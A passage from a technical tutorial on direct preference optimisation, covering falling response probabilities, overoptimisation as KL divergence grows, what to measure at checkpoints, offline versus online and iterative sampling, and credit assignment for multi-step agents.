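and the rejected response's by $1 - \lambda_w$. In the opening example, $\lambda_w$ rises from 0.51 to 0.57. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a safety dataset, Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. But when both weights are near one half, the loss is nearly the same as DPO with $\beta$ halved, so the gains may partly come from weaker regularisation. The theory also assumes that the gradients of different responses' logits hardly overlap, which rules out the mechanism that Razin and colleagues identified.

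### Penalising a fall in the preferred response

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty to keep the preferred response's probability high. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they did this because DPO can lose accuracy when the two responses differ by only a few edits, as two solutions to a maths problem might.

A penalty of this kind can subtract

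$$\beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

from the implicit reward gap inside the loss. In the opening example the preferred response fell by 10, so the gap becomes $0.1 \times (18 - 10\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 0.371, still an improvement on 0.693. Any $\lambda$ above 1.8 makes the loss worse than before training, so the optimiser would no longer gain by lowering both responses in this way.

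Razin and colleagues found that CHES predicted displacement on UltraFeedback, while edit distance did not. Edit distance is therefore a poor filter for ordinary chat data. Pal and colleagues' explanation could still hold for near-identical pairs, because UltraFeedback's responses come from different models and probably rarely differ by only a few words.

Yan and colleagues tried a simpler change, using a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response than for the preferred one. The share of answers with full marks rose only from 29.9% to 30.1% on one maths test and from 80.2% to 81.2% on another. In a separate experiment, reducing the rejected response's $\beta$ too far made poems worse.

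### When a fall in both probabilities is harmless

Even perfect training can lower the average log probability of preferred responses. In the three-response example from the derivation of DPO, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ was 1. If the developer samples pairs from the reference policy and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average log probability at the exact optimum is 0.08 lower than at the start for preferred responses and 0.46 lower for rejected ones. The average reward still rises from 0.5 to 1.06. The average log probability of preferred responses falls because training makes response A, the worst of the three, less likely. A is so common under the reference policy that it is often the preferred response, either because it was paired with another copy of itself or because it beat a better response by chance.

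Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a more general reason. If developers first fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

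The right side is zero at the start and negative for any other policy, so a fall means only that the policy has moved. It may have moved towards better responses than those in the data, which can happen when the model generalises correctly from shared features.

A rise in probability doesn't guarantee quality either. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 13B on maths problems with preferred and rejected answers from different sources. They used the larger Baichuan2 33B to approximate the model's own answers. Before training, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the model's answers.

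| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Change in preferred log probability per token | Change in rejected log probability per token | Full marks after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2 33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 33B | Qwen 7B | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% |

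The best result came from the only run in which the preferred answers became less likely, and the same was true when Yan and colleagues trained the 33B model. They attribute the best run's success to the slow fall in the probability of its rejected answers, but that fall was steepest in the second-best run. The table shows that whether preferred answers become more or less likely is an unreliable measure of quality. It doesn't show that falling probabilities help, because the data differed between runs.

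### How quality changes with KL divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in RLHF by using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels, optimised policies against the second, and tracked the policies' scores under the first. Rafailov and colleagues looked for overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that uses a hinge loss.

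"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" compares DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset at four points during the single training epoch and at its end. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model increased.

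With a small $\beta$, most 6.9B models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then declined in quality as their KL divergence kept growing. Larger models were less prone to this decline. The 1B model moved further from its reference at the same $\beta$ and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

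Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so if $a$ is three times $b$, quality is highest at a KL divergence of about 55. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but not this particular formula.

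Part of the decline may come from length, since DPO often exaggerates a preference for long responses in its data. A length penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for policies that had moved less from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models rely more on simple features, such as length, when they have limited capacity or are kept close to the reference model.

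They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, where they could calculate the probability of every path. The training data consisted of three demonstrations and one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to only a few of them, although the results for DPO varied a lot between repeats. This makes missing data a likely cause of overoptimisation, but the experiment doesn't show how much missing data contributed to the decline in summary quality.

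With only 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single peak. A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed a similar trend for DPO and SLiC. Huang and colleagues found a similar result with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, where DPO's win rate fell with each extra epoch. All these models are small, and the best stopping point for a larger one could be quite different.

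### Ranking accuracy and what it misses

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. It is easily confused with implicit reward accuracy, which depends on the log ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the released models tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets.

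On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four such models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after dividing log probabilities by length. Chen and colleagues also calculated how accurately a model that exactly optimized the objective would rank pairs, given the same reference models and the true proportions of annotators who preferred each response. For a typical $\beta$, it would rank at least 93% of pairs correctly without dividing by length.

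One reason for the gap is that the reference model may rank the rejected response above the preferred one. In the earlier case where the reference makes the rejected response $e^{20}$ times as likely, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has to bring the loss below 0.127 to reverse the order, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient is only 0.12. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference's rankings, even on its training data.

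Neither ranking accuracy nor implicit reward accuracy is a good basis for deciding when to stop training. Ranking accuracy rose with win rate early in Chen and colleagues' training runs, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between win rate and either implicit reward accuracy or the loss. In the opening example, the preferred response becomes 22,000 times less likely, yet the pair counts as correct on both measures before and after the drop, except that the implicit rewards are initially tied.

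### What to measure at each checkpoint

Because quality can peak early, developers should save checkpoints at perhaps 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the first epoch. At each one, they can use the same prompts to make the following measurements.

- **Log probabilities of held-out pairs.** Record the preferred and rejected responses separately, in total and per token. Look for large falls in single tokens, especially near the start, because an average can hide them.
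- **KL divergence on fresh samples.** Average the log ratio to the reference over responses sampled from the current policy. The dataset's responses can't replace these samples. In the opening example, the preferred response would give an "estimate" of −10, although a KL divergence is never negative.
- **Length.** Record the average length of the fresh samples and the share that reach the token limit.
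- **Held-out accuracy.** Calculate both implicit reward accuracy and ranking accuracy, and compare them with the same measures on training pairs.
- **Judged quality.** Have a judge compare the fresh samples with the reference policy's responses, in both orders. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Developers should also track each behaviour the model must keep, such as refusing unsafe requests, on its own set of prompts, because a general win rate could stay the same even if refusals fell by half.

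| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both log probabilities fall slowly and judged quality rises | The policy is moving to better responses | Continue |
| Both fall, and fresh samples contradict the preferred responses | Harmful displacement | Stop, remove very similar pairs, or penalise falls in the preferred response |
| Rejected responses fall steeply from an already low probability | Easy negatives | Use rejected responses that the model might actually write |
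| Preferred responses rise but quality falls | The data's style is worse than the model's own | Check the preferred responses against the model's |
| KL divergence keeps growing while quality falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the best checkpoint, then try a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps |
| Length grows and wins disappear at equal length | The policy is exploiting length | Balance lengths within the training pairs |
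| Training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy stays flat | Memorised labels | Stop earlier or collect more pairs |

These explanations are tentative, and reading twenty or thirty fresh responses will often settle which one applies. For example, a fall in both log probabilities can reflect harmless rewording or a change of meaning, and a reader can tell which only from the text.

A sensible rule is to stop training when judged quality is below its best value by more than the noise at two consecutive checkpoints, and then return to the best checkpoint. If several checkpoints are about equally good, the one with the smallest KL divergence is the safest choice. A clear loss of an essential behaviour is reason to stop at once, even if the average win rate is still rising. The highest of six noisy win rates is probably an overestimate, so developers should measure the chosen checkpoint again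 on new prompts before comparing it with other models.

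## Deciding whether to sample from the current policy

Early stopping limits the damage when a policy drifts away from its dataset, but it also limits how much the policy can learn. To let it learn more, a developer can sample new responses from the policy and train it on comparisons between them.

### What each option requires

| Option | Who writes the responses | When the developer needs labels |
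|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Any models or people | Before training |
| Own responses, sampled once | The starting model | Before training |
| Iterative DPO | The latest model, once per round | Before each round |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the policy, updated every $s$ steps | Throughout training |
| Online DPO | The current policy | At every step |

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) gives Llama 3 as an example of iterative DPO. Llama 3's developers ran several rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, updating the reference and sampling new responses in each round.

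The labels can come from people, a reward model or a checker, which is a program that compares an answer with a known solution. People are too slow to label responses at every step, so online and semi-online training normally use a reward model or a checker. HyPO also samples text from the current policy, but it doesn't need labels for that text.

New labels from people add information about preferences, but they are expensive. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) propose a method that needs fewer of them. (It is unrelated to HyPO, despite the similar name.) In each round, two policies write one response each and a person picks the better one. The algorithm then applies the DPO loss to all the new pairs and a random sample of old ones. An extra term lowers the probability of responses the model already tends to write, which encourages it to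 try others. Bose and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, this combination can beat the best possible guarantees for purely offline or purely online learning, even if the old data do not cover the best policy.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

Most of the early evidence for sampling comes from 2024 experiments on models that are weak by today's standards. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with a carefully tuned PPO on dialogue and programming tasks, and PPO did better in every experiment. They attribute PPO's performance mainly to large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Their 34-billion-parameter PPO model scored 22.4% on the CodeContest programming problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode 41B, but AlphaCode is not a DPO model, so this gap doesn't measure PPO's advantage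 over DPO.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the policies PPO can reach by exact optimisation are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. Their example has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, which the first response wins. A policy that gives the responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach it because a PPO policy cannot produce the third response, which has zero probability under the reference.

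This difference arises only when the reference policy gives some response zero probability. If the reference gives every response some probability, as a softmax does, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. That implicit reward fits the comparisons as well as any reward model could, so DPO and RLHF have the same set of optimal policies. PPO's practical advantage must therefore come from something outside the theorem, such as bounded reward models or imperfect optimisation.

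An experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses supports this. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the data, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO gave the missing responses little probability despite the reward model's errors, because its KL penalty applied to the responses it sampled.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares supervised, contrastive and on-policy methods, and recommends sampling from the policy or using a loss that lowers the probability of some responses, as DPO's does. Both make training more mode-seeking, meaning the policy can concentrate on a few good responses instead of keeping some probability on every response in the data.

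### Offline against online training with the same loss

Comparing DPO with PPO changes both the algorithm and the source of the responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of the source by using the IPO loss throughout. The offline runs trained on the recorded comparisons. The online runs sampled new responses and labelled them with a preference model trained on those same comparisons. A separate preference model evaluated the results.

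One comparison of online and offline training used four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on every dataset. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline results came from a sweep over many settings and the online results from a single one, so tuning doesn't explain the online advantage.

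Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations:

- **More varied data.** Online training sees responses from many versions of the policy, but this didn't convincingly account for the gap.
- **Better data.** The recorded responses may have been poor, but their quality alone didn't account for the gap either.
- **More accurate classification.** Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred response in a pair, yet they wrote worse responses.
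- **The contrastive loss.** The gap remained with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses.
- **Model size.** Larger policies still showed the gap.

Offline training improved when the dataset's responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy. Collecting such responses amounts to doing the first stage of online training in advance.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model generating the responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths and on chat. In maths, a checker marked each answer right or wrong, and each pair contained one right answer and one wrong answer. Chat has no correct answer to check against, so they paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

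They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average.

| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
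| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

The first two columns are maths tests and the last two are chat tests with GPT-4o as the judge. (The paper's main chat table appears to have two column headings swapped. The AlpacaEval figures here follow its later table, which gives two of the same values under the other heading.)

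In maths, updating the generator every $s = 100$ steps worked as well as updating it at every step. In chat, $s = 100$ was too unstable, but $s = 5$ and $s = 10$ came close to online training on most measures. The semi-online method is attractive because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next $s$ steps in parallel.

The offline runs trained on responses from the starting model, so unfamiliar text from other models wasn't a problem. But they lacked responses from later versions of the policy. Matching the dataset to the reference model therefore solves only part of the problem.

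Training on fresh samples caused other problems. Online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes collapsed into very short maths answers, and updating the reference helped prevent this. The policy's next-token distribution became much less random during maths training, and an entropy bonus didn't reliably stop this. Chat responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards longer responses. Online training on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both tasks together gave 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

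The log probability of preferred maths responses didn't fall much, though such a fall is a familiar problem with DPO. Adding a supervised term to prevent it brought no benefit. This may be because the rejected responses were recent samples, so DPO wasn't pushing down text that was already improbable.

### Stale samples in reinforcement learning

A similar choice arises in large reinforcement learning systems that run asynchronously. These systems keep generating text while the policy updates, so some responses come from an older version. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions the model that wrote a response can lag behind the model in training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how a tight limit can force either generation or training to wait.

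GRPO and similar methods often correct for staleness with importance weights. They multiply a response's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher, the weight for the whole response is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. In a batch where 63 other responses have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is

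$$\frac{(145 + 63)^2}{145^2 + 63} \approx 2.$$

The 64 responses then give an estimate about as precise as two equally weighted ones would. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) also links stale samples to large weights and noisier gradients. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and choose a baseline that reduces the noise. Their training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old, and on a task with tool use it matched the performance of synchronous training 2.5 times as fast.

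*COPC* (2026) points out that even with importance weights, a token's estimated advantage depends on how the older policy finished the response. On a search task, most of the asynchronous methods the paper compares collapsed late in training, while a method that corrects both the weights and the advantages remained stable.

DPO has no importance weights, and its exact optimum under ideal conditions doesn't depend on where the responses came from. This may explain why it tolerated an interval of 100 steps in maths. But it also means that a DPO developer can't use results for GRPO to decide how old samples can safely be.

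### Why sampling helps without new information

When a reward model trained only on the original comparisons labels new responses, it adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that offline and online training have the same solutions if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and optimisation is exact. With a reference policy, they also require that the policy class contain the unrestricted optimum. Any benefit from sampling must therefore come from a failure of at least one of these conditions.

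The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with the DPO loss and the same settings for every run. Each online run sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
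| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| New samples from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| New samples from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

These runs sampled a batch of responses before training, so they correspond to one round of iterative DPO. Even this limited resampling helped. The new pairs also had an advantage unrelated to freshness, because the best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more clearly than two summaries in an ordinary dataset.

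One explanation for the gain is that sampling from the current policy improves coverage. Fixed comparisons can leave the probabilities of missing responses undetermined, and sampling finds the ones that training has made common. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy almost never wrote $y_3$, but the far policy wrote it 90% of the time. If two responses were sampled from the far policy, at least one would be $y_3$ 99% of the time. Training with a reward model that scored $y_3$ correctly, or even cautiously, could then lower its probability.

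Song and colleagues' results support this explanation, since penalising KL divergence on fresh samples improved DPO. However, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives three reasons to think that poor control of the KL divergence isn't the full explanation. The penalty didn't make DPO perform as well as fully online methods, SimPO does well with no explicit constraint, and the online and offline runs in the table used the same form of regularisation. Tang and colleagues reject data variety as an explanation, but this is weaker evidence against coverage, because a varied dataset may still contain few of the responses that the trained policy produces.

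A further experiment suggests that the source of the responses matters a good deal. When the SFT model generated all the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, offline DPO reached a win rate of 56.8% with the smaller model. New samples from the SFT model raised this to 58.8%, a gain of only 2 points, compared with 6.4 in the first experiment. But new samples from the DPO model raised the win rate to 65.2%, so resampling after the policy had changed still brought a clear gain. GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results, which may have inflated all three figures.

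### Judging and generating

Swamy and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call the generation-verification gap. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku puzzle. A simple reward model may therefore take fewer comparisons to learn than a policy. Reinforcement learning turns the reward model into a policy, so the two-stage method only has to choose among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies that the network can represent.

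Their theorem seems to rule this out, because there are as many possible reward models as policies. They rely instead on the fact that neural networks tend to need less data to learn simpler functions. Shi and colleagues showed a similar statistical advantage for an explicit reward in a two-token example, using an estimator that favours sparse solutions.

Several results in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* fit this account. A 1.4B reward model chose among a 6.9B policy's summaries about as well as a 6.9B reward model did, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for resampling raised the win rate by only about half a point, so extra training examples don't seem to matter much.

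Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if judging were no easier than generating. They tested this with the 1.4B model, first on two-word summaries. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with a hidden reference summary. Online training scored 0.352 and offline DPO scored 0.354.

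Both results have other possible explanations. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about $2.5 \times 10^9$ two-token responses, so short summaries are easier for a dataset to cover as well as easier to generate. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, so its scores may have been inaccurate.

Other evidence weighs against the idea that a policy must learn to generate good responses before its implicit reward can be accurate. In Razin and colleagues' graph experiment, the implicit reward was accurate even though the model couldn't produce a correct route. Lin and colleagues also found little difference between implicit and explicit rewards on held-out pairs from the training source, whereas Swamy and colleagues found a consistent advantage for explicit ones. The generation-verification gap is a plausible part of the explanation, but the experiments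 don't separate its effect from that of coverage.

### Training on other models' responses

Sampling from the policy isn't always the best use of compute. Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama 8B and Mistral 7B models with four losses, including DPO, using either the dataset's responses or new ones sampled from the starting model. The better source depended on the dataset. Most methods did best with the dataset's responses on Magpie-Air, where those came from a stronger model, and with new samples on UltraFeedback, where the dataset's responses were worse than the starting models' own.

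The strength of regularisation also mattered in Matrenok and colleagues' experiments with their own method, QRPO. Responses from the starting model gave better results at $\beta = 0.1$, but the strong responses in Magpie-Air gave the best results of all at $\beta = 0.003$. They warn that such weak regularisation suits narrow tasks better than a large post-training pipeline, where the policy would move too far from its starting point.

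QRPO itself shows a way to use the starting model's samples while training offline. It replaces each response's reward with $q$, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. When rewards are continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference, so the normaliser from DPO's derivation has a simple value:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

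QRPO can then fit a separate target for each response instead of only the difference between two. At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200, so a response better than all the reference's samples should become 10 times as probable, and a median response should fall to about 7% of its original probability. QRPO needs a reward model and one to 20 reference samples per prompt, but no sampling during training. After training on UltraFeedback, the Llama model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 49.8% with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO. The Mistral model's was 38.8% with both.

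The Olmo 3 recipe pairs responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model instead of sampling from the current policy. The reasoning, known as delta learning, is that the contrast between the two responses can be useful even when neither is very good.

Suppose a model already writes answers of quality 5, and a preference pair contains answers of quality 2 and 1. Imitating the preferred answer would make the model worse. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers instead, so it can improve the model if whatever makes the 2 better than the 1 would also improve a 5. Greater accuracy might be such a difference. But if the main difference is length or formatting, DPO will exaggerate that.

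Pairs from other models are a reasonable alternative to sampling from the current policy when the differences between their preferred and rejected responses teach the model something it lacks. But fine-tuning on the preferred responses first can make the model worse. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on UltraFeedback's preferred responses cut the Llama model's win rate from 18.1% to 9.8%.

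### When repeated rounds settle, oscillate or collapse

Each round of iterative DPO changes both the policy and the data for the next round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (February 2026) analyses this feedback using IPO, whose exact optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{B(y)/\beta}$, where $B(y)$ is the response's Borda count under the sampling distribution $\mu$. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so the conditions below are converted.)

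Even in a single round, the sampling distribution $\mu$ can change the ranking. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A beats both alternatives, but IPO with a uniform reference ranks A above B only if C makes up less than about 3.2% of the samples, so sampling from a policy that rarely produces C would help. The paper proves that no single sampling distribution puts such a winner first for every set of preferences, though a suitable one exists for each set.

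Sampling better responses can also make the policy more extreme. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −4 and preferences follow Bradley-Terry. If 90% of the samples are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, then A and B have similar win rates, and IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ makes A 1.4 times as probable as B. If the samples are half A and half B, IPO makes A 10 times as probable as B. Exact DPO would give the same ratio between A and B in both cases, because Bradley-Terry holds.

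For repeated rounds, the paper mixes old and new components:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{B_t(y)/\beta}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\mu_0.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the policy, and $\lambda$ is the share of samples that come from the current policy. $B_t$ is the Borda count under $\mu_t$.

If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and the reference and $\mu_0$ are uniform, the policy keeps oscillating when

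$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

For the earlier cycle of two-thirds preferences, $a$ is one sixth. With a fixed reference and only fresh samples, oscillation starts when $\beta$ falls below about 0.096. Taking half the samples from the fixed distribution lowers this threshold to 0.048, while letting the reference follow the policy with $\alpha = 0.9$ raises it to 0.22.

The paper also proves that the rounds always settle on one policy if

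$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1,$$

where $P$ is the matrix of preference probabilities and the norm is the largest singular value after subtracting one half from every entry. For the same cycle with a fixed reference and only fresh samples, this guarantees convergence for $\beta$ above 0.144. Neither condition decides what happens between 0.096 and 0.144.

Consistent preferences carry a different risk. If the responses have a clear order and the reference always becomes the latest policy ($\alpha = 1$), the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. With $\alpha$ below 1, a policy that has settled satisfies

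$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{B(y)/(\beta(1-\alpha))}.$$

Partly updating the reference thus has the same long-run effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $1-\alpha$. With two responses, a reward gap of 1, a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the better response ends up with 91% of the probability at $\alpha = 0$ and 99% at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the other response almost never appears. Under this formula, the original reference also keeps its influence for any $\alpha$ below 1, although the paper describes that influence as fading over the rounds.

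In simulations with preference matrices built from the HelpSteer dataset, larger values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillations in 118 cyclic cases and more concentrated policies in 4,924 consistently ordered ones. The simulations applied the formula to four responses at a time, without training a language model. The researchers scored each pair on a randomly chosen quality, which can create cycles, so the counts don't show how often people's preferences are cyclic. The paper reports similar behaviour for DPO.

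### When to stay offline and when to resample

A fixed dataset is enough when its preferred responses are clearly better than the model's own and judged quality is still improving. It is also the better choice when nobody can reliably judge new responses. Before using a reward model for resampling, a developer can take about 300 pairs of the current policy's responses, have people label them, and measure how often the reward model agrees. At 70% agreement, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. If agreement is close to 50%, the reward model's labels on new samples will be little better than chance.

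Resampling is worth trying when the dataset's responses are worse than the model's, or when quality peaks early in training because the policy has moved away from the data. It is especially attractive with a checker, which labels responses with little effort and, unlike a frozen reward model, adds new information about which answers are correct. The smallest first step is to label one batch of the starting model's own responses. If training on that batch helps, the developer can sample another from the trained policy.

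Semi-online training makes sense if a second round improves results further and the infrastructure can support it. An interval of 10 steps is a reasonable starting point because it worked for both maths and chat in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Keeping some older pairs and a partly fixed reference reduces the risk of oscillation and collapse.

After each round, judges should compare the new policy with several earlier ones, not only the last, because preferences can be cyclic. Each policy can beat the one before it while the third still loses to the first. The developer should also sample several responses per prompt and check that they still differ where variety is useful. If the newest policy loses to an older one, or the reward model's scores rise while people's ratings don't, further rounds need new human labels or a stronger anchor.

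## Training on tasks with many steps

A comparison between two complete samples doesn't show which part of either one made the difference. This hardly matters for a short answer, but it matters more for an agent (a model that uses tools or websites to complete a task), which may take dozens of actions before anyone judges the result.

### What a single label leaves out

A trajectory is the full record of a task, including the prompt, the agent's actions and the observations it receives. Suppose an agent takes 14 actions and only the twelfth is wrong. If its trajectory is the rejected one in a preference pair, DPO lowers the probability of all 14 actions. The 13 good actions also appear in preferred trajectories, where DPO raises their probability, so with enough data the two effects roughly cancel. Working out which actions led to success or failure is called credit assignment.

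Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much data this takes. They consider tasks with $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a dataset that records only a noisy total for each trajectory. Their pessimistic algorithm fits step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs on the order of $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C$ measures how well the data cover the best policy's states and actions. No algorithm can improve on the $H^4$ factor. When the data include a reward for every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so having only the total requires about 14 times as much data on a 14-step task, ignoring constants.

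Ren and Xie prove a similar guarantee for comparisons between trajectories, with extra constants that depend on the preference model. Like the exponential factor in χPO's guarantee, these constants can be large when the trajectories' total rewards differ widely.

The problem is much harder if the task succeeds only when every step does. Suppose each step has two possible actions, one of them right, and the data contain random choices. A trajectory succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, and a failure reveals almost nothing about which step went wrong. Ren and Xie prove that for such tasks any offline method can fall short of the best policy by at least

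$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\big)$$

with $n$ trajectories. Getting the shortfall below one eighth takes over 4,000 trajectories for 14 steps and over 268 million for 30. With an accurate label for every step, one trajectory would be enough, because a wrong action reveals the right one. Real agents don't start from random choices, though. One that is right 90% of the time at each step already completes 23% of 14-step tasks.

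An agent that makes an early mistake needs to recover from a state that successful trajectories may never contain. With a 2% chance of error per step, an agent has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps.

### The token-level reading of DPO

DPO's original derivation treats the whole response as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by treating each token as an action. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and any token can have a reward. The objective is the total reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the tokens' log ratios.

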